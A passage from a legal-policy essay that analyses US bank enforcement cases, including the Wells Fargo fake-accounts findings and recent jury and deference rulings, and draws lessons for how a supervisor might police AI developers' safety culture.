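In an early case, *In the Matter of Bay Bank & Trust Co* (1994), the FDIC came close to charging a family-controlled bank in Panama City, Florida, with being badly run. Examiners saw the bank's condition worsen between March 1990 and November 1991 and gave it an overall rating of 4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In November 1992 the FDIC charged it with hazardous lending, too little capital and inadequate income. The FDIC also charged it with inadequate board supervision and with keeping managers whose policies harmed the bank and endangered its deposits.

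The bank blamed the economy, but the administrative law judge found that the bank's own practices were the main cause. He also found that the FDIC had proved every unsafe practice it alleged except excessive overhead. The FDIC's board adopted his decision in April 1994.

An order to stop having harmful managers would be nearly impossible to enforce without more detail, so the board added specifics that an examiner could check later. It listed the lending failures, such as giving credit without current financial statements and letting customers run overdrafts without proper limits. It referred the bank to a particular page of the 1991 examination report for the weak internal controls. The bank had 120 days to install a new chief executive, a new chief operating officer and a proven senior lender. An independent person or committee also had to assess every officer and staff member.

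The management charge added little here, because the bad loans alone would have justified an order. It is harder for an agency to charge weak management before losses appear. The OCC tried to do this when it charged Patrick Adams over missing controls at a profitable bank, but Curry dismissed the case without findings.

### Sales goals and ignored warnings at Wells Fargo

The largest test of the method concerns Wells Fargo's retail business, the Community Bank, which had more than 6,000 branches. Employees who missed their sales goals for accounts, cards and other products could lose pay or their jobs. According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), thousands of employees cheated to meet the goals between 2013 and 2016. They opened accounts that customers had not asked for, moved customers' money between accounts without consent (known as simulated funding),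 falsely told customers that some products came only in a package, and delayed opening accounts until the next sales period.

The consultancy PwC later identified about 1.9 million accounts from those years that it could not rule out as unauthorised, about a million of which involved simulated funding.

Senior staff had plenty of warning. Two people who held the post of chief administrative officer believed by 2013 that the problem was systemic. In November 2013 the head of internal investigations asked in an email whether they really needed a monthly report "to tell us we have a systemic issue". A month later a human resources manager complained about meetings that kept returning to the same issues with "different names again and again". The *Los Angeles Times* wrote about the misconduct. From January 2013 to January 2016 the bank dismissed 3,477 people for it but left the sales goals in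 place, so other employees faced the same pressure.

### What the company agreed to

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the city and county of Los Angeles. In the settlement, the OCC cited unsafe or unsound practices in the bank's sales and its oversight of them. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding company, went further in February 2018. It criticised the company for pursuing sales and growth without adequate risk management, and barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its board's oversight and its controls. The Federal Reserve lifted this asset cap in June 2025.

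The cap is probably the most severe step a US agency has taken over a large bank's culture, but the company consented to it, so the Federal Reserve never had to prove at a hearing that weak oversight was an unsafe or unsound practice or that it justified a limit on growth. Another supervisor can cite the order as something a company once accepted, but it is poor authority for what a judge would uphold. One clear merit of the order as a remedy is that the Federal Reserve did not have to prescribe attitudes, because the directors had a strong financial reason to fix the controls and had to produce plans that officials could check.

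### What the OCC proved against the risk officer

The OCC also pursued individual executives, most of whom settled. Three contested their charges: Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's group risk officer; David Julian, the chief auditor; and Paul McLinko, who led the audit of the Community Bank. Their joint hearing lasted 38 days. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) announced that Michael Hsu, the acting Comptroller, had ruled against all three.

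In Russ Anderson's case Hsu found four kinds of unsafe or unsound practice. The first was that she had not challenged the pay scheme. Bank policies required a risk officer to offer "credible challenge", meaning to put an informed alternative view to the leaders of the business, and she admitted this was part of her job. Hsu found that she knew the sales goals were driving misconduct and did not press Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, or Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer, to change them. An OCC examiner testified to steps she should have taken, such as arguing for a policy against firing people who missed their goals, seeking to withhold credit for doubtful accounts, and pushing for tighter controls on new ones.

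Russ Anderson answered that she had no power to lower the goals and that her superiors already knew about the problem. Hsu replied that their knowledge did not excuse her, and that an officer who cannot change something has all the more reason to press the people who can. She also said that she had challenged the goals in conversation, but Hsu gave this no weight because she had only her own testimony to support it.

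Hsu also found that she had failed to pass warnings up. Loughlin testified that she was slow to raise problems and that other group risk officers did so sooner, so Hsu could compare her with her peers as well as with the written policy. Loughlin's testimony should be treated with some caution because he had settled the OCC's case against him for $1.25 million in January 2020, but two other members of the central risk staff gave similar accounts.

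A further finding was that, from July 2014, her team's programme to detect simulated funding flagged only the top 0.01 per cent of employees for suspicious activity, about four people a month. In April 2015 the team widened this to the top 0.05 per cent, or about 18 people. A cut-off of this kind flags the same share of staff however many are cheating, so it could not show how common cheating was. Hsu roughly estimated that the monitoring caught employees responsible for about 24,500 of the million accounts with simulated funding, or some 2.4 per cent. In 2014 the team also reviewed 10,964 allegations that had not gone straight to investigators, and referred 693 of them.

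Finally, Hsu found that Russ Anderson had misled examiners in 2015. When they asked how the bank detected the misconduct, she did not mention the cut-offs. She said nobody had asked about them. An examiner testified that bank officers should answer candidly and that it was not her job as an examiner to interrogate them. Hsu also found that Russ Anderson had falsely told examiners that nobody lost a job for missing sales goals.

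Two parts of this reasoning would trouble a court more than the rest. Hsu wrote that failing to meet responsibilities under the bank's own policies departed from accepted standards. Curry had been more careful in the Adams case, where he treated the bank's documents only as evidence of what Adams knew. Hsu had more support on the failure to pass warnings up, because the OCC had also told managers in its governance handbook to report material risks promptly.

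He also relied largely on the amount of continuing misconduct to infer that the controls were inadequate. Russ Anderson pointed to seven other measures, including staff training, better handling of complaints and the end of a January sales drive, which she had helped bring about. He rejected most of them mainly because the cheating continued. This comes close to holding a risk officer responsible for the result. The inference is sound for the monitoring programme, whose design explains why it caught so few people, but much weaker for training.

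An AI supervisor could rarely use such an inference anyway, because a developer's failed controls may cause no measurable harm until there is a disaster. Officials would have to test the controls directly. If a developer's reviewers found three dangerous behaviours in a model and outside testers found 40, the gap would be evidence that the review was weak, even if nobody had been hurt.

### How the findings ended

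Culture did appear in the OCC's evidence. Accenture, a consultancy, had interviewed about 470 randomly chosen employees in 2015, and many described activities that pointed to improper sales. In 2017 the independent directors blamed "the distortion of the Community bank's sales culture". Hsu used such reports to establish that the misconduct was systemic. Russ Anderson objected that none of them proved it alone. Hsu conceded that she "might have a point" if there had been only one report. She also complained that nobody had defined "widespread", and Hsu answered that the question was whether the misconduct posed a risk that she had a duty to manage.

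The OCC (2025) summarised the case against Julian in the same form, saying that he had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct, to escalate it adequately, and to consider such failures when recommending pay.

Little of this survived as precedent, because all three former executives asked appeals courts to review the decisions and then settled. The OCC (2025) announced Julian's and McLinko's settlements in April. According to RegReport's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025), the agency had asked for $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko in 2020, then raised the penalties to $7 million and $1.5 million in January 2025. The final penalties were $100,000 and $50,000. In November 2025 Russ Anderson signed a consent order that "essentially replaces" the January order, according to RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order*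 (2025).

| Action | How officials reached it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, consumer bureau and Los Angeles against the bank, 2016 | Consent | $185 million paid |
| Federal Reserve's order and asset cap, 2018 | Consent | Cap lifted in June 2025 |
| OCC against Julian and McLinko, January 2025 | Findings after a contested hearing | Settled for $150,000 in all, with personal cease-and-desist orders |
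| OCC against Russ Anderson, January 2025 | Findings after a contested hearing | $10 million penalty and industry ban replaced by a consent order with no penalty |

American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* contrasts the auditors' payments with the $8.5 million that Hsu had ordered. The OCC told Banking Dive that its actions against eleven former executives were all "warranted and fully supported", and that it had restricted Russ Anderson's work in banking. The lower payments may reflect legal doubts or simply new leadership at the agency. No appeals court decided whether failing to challenge a pay scheme is an unsafe or unsound practice. Hsu's decision shows in detail how to build such a case but has little legal force.

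### The management rating and the heightened standards

Bank supervisors also have two tools that address culture more openly. One is the management rating, the "M" in the ratings that examiners give each bank. It covers how well directors and managers identify and control risks and respond to auditors and supervisors. A poor rating has consequences, such as the loss of "well managed" status, but it is a judgement and does not require the bank to do anything.

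One provision of Section 8 lets an agency "deem" a bank to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if the bank's latest examination report rates its management less than satisfactory and the bank does not correct the deficiency. Read literally, this lets the agency seek a cease-and-desist order without separately proving harm. The agency still needs a factual basis for the rating and must be able to describe the uncorrected deficiency. The text of the 2026 rule does not mention this power. A regulation cannot repeal a power that Congress granted, but agencies that want examiners to concentrate on finances are unlikely to use it much.

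The basis for the rating may also narrow. In May 2026 the council of federal and state bank supervisors proposed tying ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The OCC and FDIC had earlier suggested that any downgrade of a bank's overall rating to 3 or below should come with an MRA or an enforcement action. They set that idea aside in the Federal Register, partly because the council's proposal was pending.

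The other tool is the OCC's heightened standards, guidelines issued in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. The guidelines divide responsibility for risk among the business units, an independent risk staff and the internal auditors. They also call for a written statement from each bank of how much risk it will take, including a description of a safe and sound risk culture. The guidelines began to apply to the largest banks in November 2014. Wells Fargo's staff were already opening false accounts by then, and continued for almost two more years.

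The agencies say in the 2026 rule that failing to meet guidelines like these is not a violation of banking law, so it cannot support an MRA on that ground. The OCC can still enforce the guidelines under a separate section of the same Act, which lets it require the bank to submit a plan for meeting the standard. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or does not carry it out, the OCC can issue an order, and violating the order can bring penalties.

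This staged process is the most useful part of the scheme for AI. An official may be unable to prove that a developer has a poor safety culture, but can easily prove that it promised in March to give its safety reviewers a direct line to the board by June and had not done so by September.

### The 2026 rule's lower ranking of policies and process

Commenters disagreed about whether the rule should rank policies, process and documentation below financial risks. One supporter said that a high percentage of supervisory findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank staff spent more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. Some also feared that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of their controls.

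The agencies replied that the opponents had asserted the link without demonstrating it, and that the claim did not match the agencies' supervisory experience. They said examiners may still make observations about weak policies, and may act when a weakness meets the rule's tests. They answered the worry about neglected controls by saying they expected banks to operate prudently.

The agencies' answer was not strong, although their criticism of the opponents was fair. The Wells Fargo case supports the opponents on one point, because the bank's controls were failing years before it agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations of its fake-accounts scandal. But one case cannot establish that untidy policies usually lead to losses, and plenty of banks with poor manuals never suffer any. It would be better to compare later losses at banks with many findings of poor policies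 and banks with few. The examination reports needed for that comparison are confidential, so the agencies were in a much better position to make it than the opponents.

If OCC examiners had applied the new definition to Wells Fargo in 2014, they would have needed to show that the sales scheme was likely to cause material financial harm to a bank earning more than $20 billion a year. They might have been able to, since the agencies look at individual business lines in a large bank and the Community Bank was Wells Fargo's largest. They could not have issued an MRA for breaches of federal consumer finance laws, which the OCC and FDIC leave to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at banks of that size. Without likely financial harm or a breach of some other banking law, examiners could only have made an observation, which the bank was free to ignore.

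Under the 2026 rule, Russ Anderson would have been in a worse position than her employer. The rule does not cover individuals, so the OCC could still charge a risk officer under the older wording for failing to challenge a pay scheme, even where it could not order the bank to change it.

The agencies' priorities make some sense for banks, because examiners can also act on warnings from capital and liquidity figures. AI developers have no equivalent figures for the danger they pose to outsiders. Before a serious accident, much of the evidence against a careless developer will concern how it reviewed its models and responded to warnings, so an AI duty cannot make process a low priority. But the banks' complaint about paperwork is also reasonable. A developer should not face an order because an official dislikes its documents or the mood of its staff.

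### A test for findings about culture

The cases suggest a test that an AI supervisor could apply before alleging that a developer's safety culture is a breach. For each incident, the official would need:

- a dated act or omission by someone with responsibility for the matter;
- a standard of prudence that the act or omission departed from;
- a link to a named danger on the statute's list of harms;
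- a record that proves these things.

An omission has no obvious date, so it is best dated from when a responsible person knew of the problem and could have acted. At Wells Fargo, emails from late 2013 establish that date. Before then, Russ Anderson might have argued that she was dealing with scattered fraud, but that argument became much harder to make afterwards.

The standard should come from outside the developer, for example from the supervisor's published notice or from ordinary practice in a related field, such as restricting who can copy sensitive files.

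To establish the link, the official has to trace the steps by which the failure could lead to a listed harm. In the Wells Fargo case, sales goals made employees fear dismissal, and that fear led them to open false accounts. Witnesses testified to each step. With AI, the last step will usually be an estimate, but an official could still show, for instance, that a skipped test was the only check on whether a model helped people make a biological weapon.

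Developers produce a great deal of evidence, such as release approvals, bug reports and internal messages, but they can stop producing it. Hsu's refusal to credit undocumented conversations suggests how a supervisor could respond. If a developer's procedures or the supervisor's notice require someone to record the reasons for a release decision, failing to record them is itself an omission with a specific date.

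An official could combine several incidents into one charge, even if none is serious enough alone. The 2026 rule already allows this for banks, since it covers acts and omissions "alone or together" with others. Some commenters wanted the agencies to act only against repeated practices, not single events. The agencies declined, partly because one event can easily be described as several. An official supervising an AI developer could use the same approach to show that ten ignored warnings add up to a material risk. Each incident should still have to breach a standard, or a supervisor could build a case from ten things that were each proper.

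The table applies the test to invented examples.

| Evidence about a developer | Does it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On 3 March an executive releases a model although reviewers have objected in writing that nobody tested whether it helps users make pathogens | Yes | The release, the objection and the missing test are all on record |
| An engineer reports that contractors can copy a dangerous model, and nobody replies for 60 days | Yes | The omission is dated, and the danger is theft |
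| A manager removes a researcher from her post a week after she tells the board that colleagues misreported test results | Yes, if messages or comparisons with other staff prove the motive | The test results must concern a listed danger |
| Bonuses depend entirely on launch dates | Only if there is also evidence that staff cut corners on safety to meet them | The pay scheme alone does not show a link to a danger |
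| In a survey, 40 per cent of staff say they would hesitate to report a safety problem | No | It describes an attitude and identifies no act |
| A chief executive mocks the safety team at a staff meeting | No | It is a dated act but does not by itself break a standard |

Not every override of a safety review should count as a breach, because that would give reviewers a veto that the statute does not. Reviewers can be wrong, and executives, like bankers, have to make the final decision about some risks. An official should ask whether the executive considered the objection and gave reasons that a careful person could accept. In the example, the executive had no test results to weigh, so the decision is hard to defend.

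An unanswered warning is usually easier to judge because nobody has to decide whether the developer's answer was right. But a large developer may receive thousands of reports, and one neglected report about a minor fault is weak evidence of a poor safety culture. Officials could sample closed reports to see whether staff investigated the serious ones. They should also reject the excuse that the boss already knew, for the reason Hsu gave. Warning someone who already knows may still speed up the response.

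Retaliation is the hardest of the three to prove. The manager will say that the researcher performed badly, and sometimes that will be true. The link to danger is also less direct, since her removal harms the public mainly by discouraging her colleagues from speaking up. Evidence that they stopped reporting problems afterwards would help establish the link. Under a law against retaliation, the official could charge it without showing any effect on safety.

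Survey answers and remarks can still support a case. Like the Accenture interviews, they can rebut a claim that a proven failure was isolated, such as Russ Anderson's defence that there were a few "hotspots". They can also prove that leaders knew about the failure. But officials should be wary of using them, or the number of complaints, to score a company. Russ Anderson cited falling complaints to the bank's ethics hotline as a sign of progress, although Accenture had found that employees were not reporting consistently. Few complaints can mean that a company is safe or that its staff are afraid to complain, and a rise may mean that people have begun to trust the system. Punishing developers for poor survey results would also give them a reason to stop surveying their staff.

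## Getting a finding through hearings and courts

An official who has assembled the evidence still has to win the case if the company contests it. This can take years in bank cases, and since 2018 the Supreme Court has changed several rules the agencies had relied on.

### From the charges to a court of appeals

A contested case starts with a notice of charges, followed by a hearing, a recommended decision, and a final ruling by the head of the agency (the Comptroller at the OCC, the board at the FDIC). An administrative law judge, who works for the executive branch, hears the witnesses without a jury. Each side may file written objections, called exceptions, to the recommended decision. The losing party has 30 days to petition either the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for the bank's home region, as the Fifth Circuit (2025) explained in a case about Cornelius Burgess, a Texas banker.

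The agency head has more power than the judge who heard the witnesses. The OCC set out the rules in its decision on Patrick Adams, the former head of T Bank. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, decides whether the agency's lawyers have shown that the charges are more likely true than not. The Comptroller may reject the judge's findings, even about which witnesses to believe, if substantial evidence supports a different view. A reviewing court defers to the Comptroller's findings rather than the judge's.

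The OCC served its charges on Adams on 26 September 2011. The judge held the hearing in Fort Worth in January and February 2012 and recommended dismissal on 8 November. The OCC's lawyers filed exceptions, and in March 2013 the Comptroller, Thomas Curry, certified that the record was complete. Section 8 gives an agency 90 days to decide after it tells the parties that a case is ready, but Curry took about 18 months. He ended the case in autumn 2014 without deciding whether Adams had been imprudent. This was three years after the charges and seven years after T Bank left the business.

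The OCC's lawyers had also added a much simpler charge, that Adams took confidential OCC documents from the bank in breach of a regulation. The judge thought this could not support an order because it did not threaten the bank's finances. Curry held that a breach of a regulation can support an order without such a threat, but he made no finding on this charge either.

Three FDIC cases against individual bankers have taken longer.

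| Banker | Charges | First final decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (OCC) | 2011 | 2014, dismissed without findings | Closed |
| Bonan (FDIC) | 2021 | 2024, ban and penalty | Upheld on appeal in August 2026 |
| Burgess (FDIC) | 2014 | 2017, ban and penalty | New recommended decision in 2022, then a court order halting the case until 2025 |
| Calcutt (FDIC) | 2013 | 2020, ban and penalty | Supreme Court sent it back in 2023; FDIC imposed the same sanctions again in April 2026 |

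In December 2015 Frank Bonan, chairman of Grand Rivers Community Bank in Illinois, pushed through a loan of about $1.26 million to a company set up for two men who worked for him. The yearly payments of $93,035 exceeded the two men's combined incomes of $89,000. Part of the loan went into an account that paid the first 18 months' rent on the building they were buying, so the bank was in effect lending the money for its own repayments. Two FDIC examiners criticised the loan the next month, but the FDIC didn't bring charges until May 2021, and its board didn't impose a ban and a $105,000 penalty until December 2024. The Seventh Circuit suspended the sanctions a month later (Jarvis 2025, *7th Circ. Halts FDIC Enforcement Order Against Ex-Bank Chair*) and upheld them in *Bonan v. FDIC* (2026), more than ten years after the examiners had criticised the loan.

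Harry Calcutt, who ran a Michigan bank, has been fighting the FDIC for even longer. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDIC had made legal errors and had to correct them itself. According to Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026), the agency has now reimposed the same ban and $125,000 penalty. Calcutt is back in the Sixth Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2026) records a brief filed in July arguing that he should have had a jury.

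### Acting before the hearing

The agencies can avoid these delays with a temporary order, which binds the bank as soon as they serve it. The bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend the order. Unless the court does so, the order normally lasts until the case ends. Slow hearings make it easier to show that harm is likely before the case ends, since harm that is unlikely within three months may be likely within three years.

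An agency can also issue a temporary order if a bank's records are so incomplete or inaccurate that the agency cannot determine the bank's financial condition. This ground would suit an AI supervisor well. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the developer's files do not show whether anyone tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons. The supervisor could hold up the release until the records were in order, without having to estimate the chance of an attack.

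Temporary orders would matter more for AI than for banks, because a frontier developer could train, release and retire several models in the three years that the Adams case lasted. A final order would then come long after the developer had finished the conduct it prohibited. If the developer had published a model's parameters, the numbers that make the model work, nobody could recall the copies.

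The same speed means a careless official could do harm with temporary orders. A three-month delay could cost a developer more than any eventual penalty, before the supervisor had proved anything at a hearing. An AI statute should make these orders expire after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, unless the supervisor has filed charges and a court agrees to an extension. It should also replace the "likely" test, which the risk of a rare catastrophe would seldom meet. The supervisor could instead have to show good reason to think that the developer was in breach and that waiting would allow an irreversible step.

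### Why most cases settle

Most bank cases end in a consent order, which the bank signs without a hearing and usually without admitting anything. The bank will have to keep dealing with the same agency about its ratings, mergers and new branches, and it knows that officials can ultimately threaten its charter or its deposit insurance. Signing also avoids legal costs and a public hearing. The agency gets an enforceable order at once, perhaps with terms that a judge would have refused to approve.

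Cases also settle after the agency has won, as the three contested Wells Fargo cases did. Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer, had petitioned the Eighth Circuit, which has opposed the financial-integrity limit more firmly than any other court. That made it about the best court the OCC could have had for testing whether failing to challenge a pay scheme is an unsafe or unsound practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anderson v. OCC* (2025) records that the petition was dismissed in October 2025 after the settlement, so the court did not rule on that question or on her right to a jury.

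Bank lawyers still study consent orders closely, because each one describes conduct that an agency considered unsafe. In practice the orders become a source of law, but a poor one, because their terms depend partly on how much the bank feared a fight and no judge has tested the agency's theory. The agencies can extend the standard a little with each settlement without ever having to defend the result. Because the courts decide few cases, old decisions remain important. One from 45 years ago, in a dispute over $80,000 in mortgage interest, still limits what bank agencies can do in Texas.

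An AI supervisor watching half a dozen large companies might go ten years without a contested decision. It could partly make up for the lack of rulings by publishing its reasons with every settlement and inviting comments before the settlement becomes final. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, already takes public comments on its proposed consent orders. These explanations still wouldn't bind a court, but other developers would know what the supervisor objected to and why.

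### Who decides what the phrase means

For decades the agencies could argue that Congress had left the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice" largely to them. Their earliest support in the appeals courts was the 1978 Groos decision, which left the "progressive definition" of such practices to the regulators. But the same court, the Fifth Circuit, limited that discretion three years later in Gulf Federal, so even in that circuit Groos never gave the agencies unlimited discretion.

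They gained a stronger argument in 1984, when the Supreme Court decided *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. If a statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept a reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. Curry relied heavily on *Chevron* in the Adams case. The judge thought the OCC had to follow the decisions of the Fifth and D.C. Circuits, the only courts Adams could have petitioned. Curry answered with *Brand X* (2005), which let agencies depart from a court's earlier reading of a statute unless the court had found its meaning plain. No court had ever found a plain meaning in "unsafe or unsound practice", so Curry concluded that the OCC could reject Gulf Federal even in a Texas case. He conceded this would probably not work in the D.C. Circuit, which had repeatedly refused Chevron deference on this Act because several agencies administer it.

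The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's long-held view persuasive. The OCC can therefore no longer avoid Gulf Federal with Curry's argument, which relied on Chevron. It would have to persuade the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court that Gulf Federal was wrongly decided, perhaps with the other arguments Curry made from the text of section 8.

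The Court kept an exception for statutes in which Congress leaves an agency some discretion, either by expressly authorising it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Judges must respect that delegation and check only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly.

It is unclear whether section 8 contains a delegation of this kind. An agency may seek a cease-and-desist order if, "in the opinion of" the agency, a bank is engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, which sounds like a grant of discretion. But those words do not appear in the penalty provisions, which cover anyone who "recklessly engages" in such a practice. Section 8 also does not require the agencies to define "unsafe or unsound practice", whereas the 1983 statute required them to set capital levels. A court could reasonably conclude that the agencies have discretion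 over orders but not penalties, although it would then have to explain why the same phrase has two meanings.

The 2026 rule probably doesn't depend on whether courts defer to the OCC and FDIC, because the agencies say in the Federal Register that they adopted their narrower definition "as a matter of policy". They would need deference much more if later leaders tried to widen the definition again.

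### Vagueness and fair notice

A company might also argue that the phrase is unconstitutionally vague. A law must give people a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits and must not leave enforcement to officials' whims. No federal appeals court seems to have struck down "unsafe or unsound practice" on this ground. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained why business regulation usually survives such challenges. Companies can be expected to look up the law and ask officials what it means, civil penalties are less serious than criminal ones, and a requirement of intent makes vagueness less unfair. Similar reasons apply to bank supervision, since banks talk to their examiners regularly and the agencies can't fine anyone for an unsafe or unsound practice without proving at least recklessness.

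An AI duty could share those features. A developer would have a stronger vagueness argument than a bank, though, because bankers have had a long time to learn what prudence means in their business. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Home Loan Bank Board, the agency Horne later chaired, write its own rules for taking over badly run savings associations. The challenge concerned the delegation of power, but the Court's reasoning also applies to vagueness. The Court said that the problems of mismanagement were as old as banking, and contrasted them with the creation of "new crimes in uncharted fields". A developer's lawyer would quote that phrase. Courts also apply the vagueness test more strictly when a law might restrict speech, which is another reason to exclude a model's lawful opinions from the duty.

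A company can accept that a standard is valid and still argue that it had no warning of how officials would apply it. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but threw out the fine because the company could not have known of that interpretation beforehand. Adams could have made the same argument about remotely created checks. Curry's reply that general guidance on new products was enough seems reasonable for an order to change future conduct but is less convincing for a $100,000 penalty.

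### Juries and the agency's own judges

The most serious recent challenge concerns who hears the case. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "Suits at common law", meaning the kinds of case heard by the English common-law courts rather than the courts of equity, which sat without juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud before its own judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that the Court first found the case "legal" because penalties punish, which means the jury right normally applies. The Court then considered an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may leave to agencies. These include immigration, public lands and, under *Atlas Roofing* (1977), some new statutory duties that did not exist at common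 law, such as workplace safety rules that resemble "a detailed building code". Fraud was an old common-law claim, so the exception did not apply.

Two appeals courts have since held that the exception protects the bank agencies. In the Fifth Circuit's *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), two former bank officers challenged the OCC's penalties. The court relied on the history of bank regulation, including Supreme Court cases going back to 1903, and held that Congress could leave such cases to the agency. The Texas Bankers Association's *Fifth Circuit Upholds OCC Enforcement as Constitutional and Timely* reports that the court also rejected the officers' other arguments, including those about the judge's appointment and the time limit for bringing charges.

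The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in Bonan's case by examining the phrase itself and asking whether courts in 1789 heard claims like the FDIC's. It found no counterpart to an "unsafe or unsound practice" claim, because the term probably came from nineteenth-century state banking laws and Congress first used it in federal banking law in 1933. The court found the FDIC's other charge, breach of fiduciary duty, much harder. Judges have enforced such duties for centuries, but in courts of equity, and the court found no sign that the duties covered bank directors in 1789. It called the question "close and challenging" and expected the Supreme Court to consider it eventually.

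The court also said in passing that Horne's definition concerns risks to a bank's solvency. That description is narrower than Horne's own words and close to the Gulf Federal standard, so a future defendant may quote it in a dispute about harm.

According to the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the Bonan reasoning is likely to cover the OCC and the Federal Reserve too, since it depends on the type of claim and not on which agency brings it. The argument weakens as a charge comes closer to common-law fraud. The question isn't settled for banks either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) records a brief urging the full Fifth Circuit to rehear that case.

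The Supreme Court may change the test in a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm. The Labor Department fined the farm about half a million dollars over its treatment of foreign workers, but the Third Circuit held that the department's claim resembled an ordinary breach-of-contract suit and belonged in court. At oral argument, the government's lawyer called a rule sending every civil penalty to court "the nuclear option", and the justices seemed divided, according to KJZZ's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026).

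A decision in March 2026 could affect orders as well as fines. The FTC had found the software company Intuit's advertisements deceptive and barred it for 20 years from advertising its products as free. An order of this kind raises no question about a jury, but the Fifth Circuit still held that the FTC had to bring the case in court, because the charge resembled old claims of fraud and deceit. The court also said that a blanket ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices does not remotely resemble a building code. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

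Defendants have also challenged the judges themselves. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative law judges are officers whom the Commission itself, not its staff, had to appoint. Burgess was already appealing when the Court ruled. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Wins Appeal Over Enforcement Action Against Bank Executive* reports that a Texas federal judge later ruled that he was entitled to a jury and blocked the FDIC's penalty. The Fifth Circuit overturned that ruling in August 2025 because section 8 bars district courts from interfering in these proceedings. Orrick's *Fifth Circuit denies petition to review district court jurisdiction over FDIC enforcement* (2026) reports that the full court refused in March to reconsider, even for challenges to the agency's structure. Bankers must therefore go through the whole hearing before a court will consider such objections.

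Bonan argued that the law protects FDIC judges too strongly against dismissal by the president. The FDIC no longer defends those protections, but Bonan lost because he couldn't show that they had affected his case. A legislature creating new judges could avoid the dispute by making them easier to dismiss. That would make them less independent, and independence matters when a judge has to rule against the agency bringing the charges, as the judge in the Adams case did.

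### What an AI supervisor would be missing

The arguments that protected the bank agencies from *Jarkesy* would work less well for an AI supervisor, which could not point to more than a century of federal regulation, as the OCC did in *Ortega*. The *Bonan* reasoning might fail too, because a duty to protect strangers from death and injury looks a lot like negligence, to which Horne compared his phrase. Courts in 1789 did not treat negligence as a separate claim, but they heard suits over careless injuries under an older form of action called trespass on the case. In a 2026 case about flavoured vapes, the Fifth Circuit relied on that action to hold that a seller was entitled to a jury. Judge Hand's formula for weighing precautions would be useful for rare catastrophes, but it comes from a negligence case and would make the resemblance stronger.

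Some features of an AI duty point the other way. In a nursing home case, the Fourth Circuit upheld an agency's penalties partly because officials could act when no resident had been harmed, whereas a common-law claim required an injury. An AI duty that covered increased risk would also apply without an injury. Specific technical requirements would help too, since they look more like a building code. But a legislature would be unwise to rest the whole scheme on this argument.

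The supervisor would also start with no past cases. Bank lawyers can argue about Gulf Federal and the Eighth Circuit's decisions, while both sides in the first AI case would have to borrow from banking, workplace safety and tort law. The supervisor's examiners would be new to the work, which would weaken any argument that courts should defer to them. If developers didn't need a licence, the supervisor would have nothing to withdraw, and a developer that needed nothing else from it could contest every finding and keep working until the last appeal ended.

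Wills's proposal to make supervision a condition of training large models would give developers a reason to settle. It might also help in court, since the Fourth Circuit stressed that nursing homes join the Medicare programme voluntarily. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a nursing home can treat private patients without joining Medicare, while a developer refused a licence could not lawfully train a large model.

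A statute could make up for much of this by settling in advance several questions that section 8 leaves open.

The statute should expressly let the supervisor define imprudent practices by regulation, within the statute's limits on which harms count and how probable they must be. A court applying *Loper Bright* would ask whether a regulation stayed within those limits. Without such a clause, the court would decide the meaning of "unsafe" itself, probably with little help from precedent. The limits also help show that Congress has not simply delegated its legislative power.

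The supervisor should publish its general expectations before bringing any case, and should normally give a developer a written finding and time to fix the problem before seeking a penalty. These steps would answer most complaints that the standard is vague. They should not be required before an order to stop, because a developer could then take each new risk once without consequence. They also should not protect anyone who knowingly took a serious risk, because that person cannot credibly claim to have been surprised.

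The supervisor could issue orders itself but seek penalties in a federal court with a jury. Penalties would take somewhat longer, but speed matters much less for them than for an order to secure or withhold a model. After *Intuit*, the statute should also let the supervisor seek orders in court if judges decide that it cannot issue them itself. Some agencies have no such fallback for penalties. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Jarkesy* lists several that can pursue penalties only in their own proceedings, including the commission that hears workplace safety cases.

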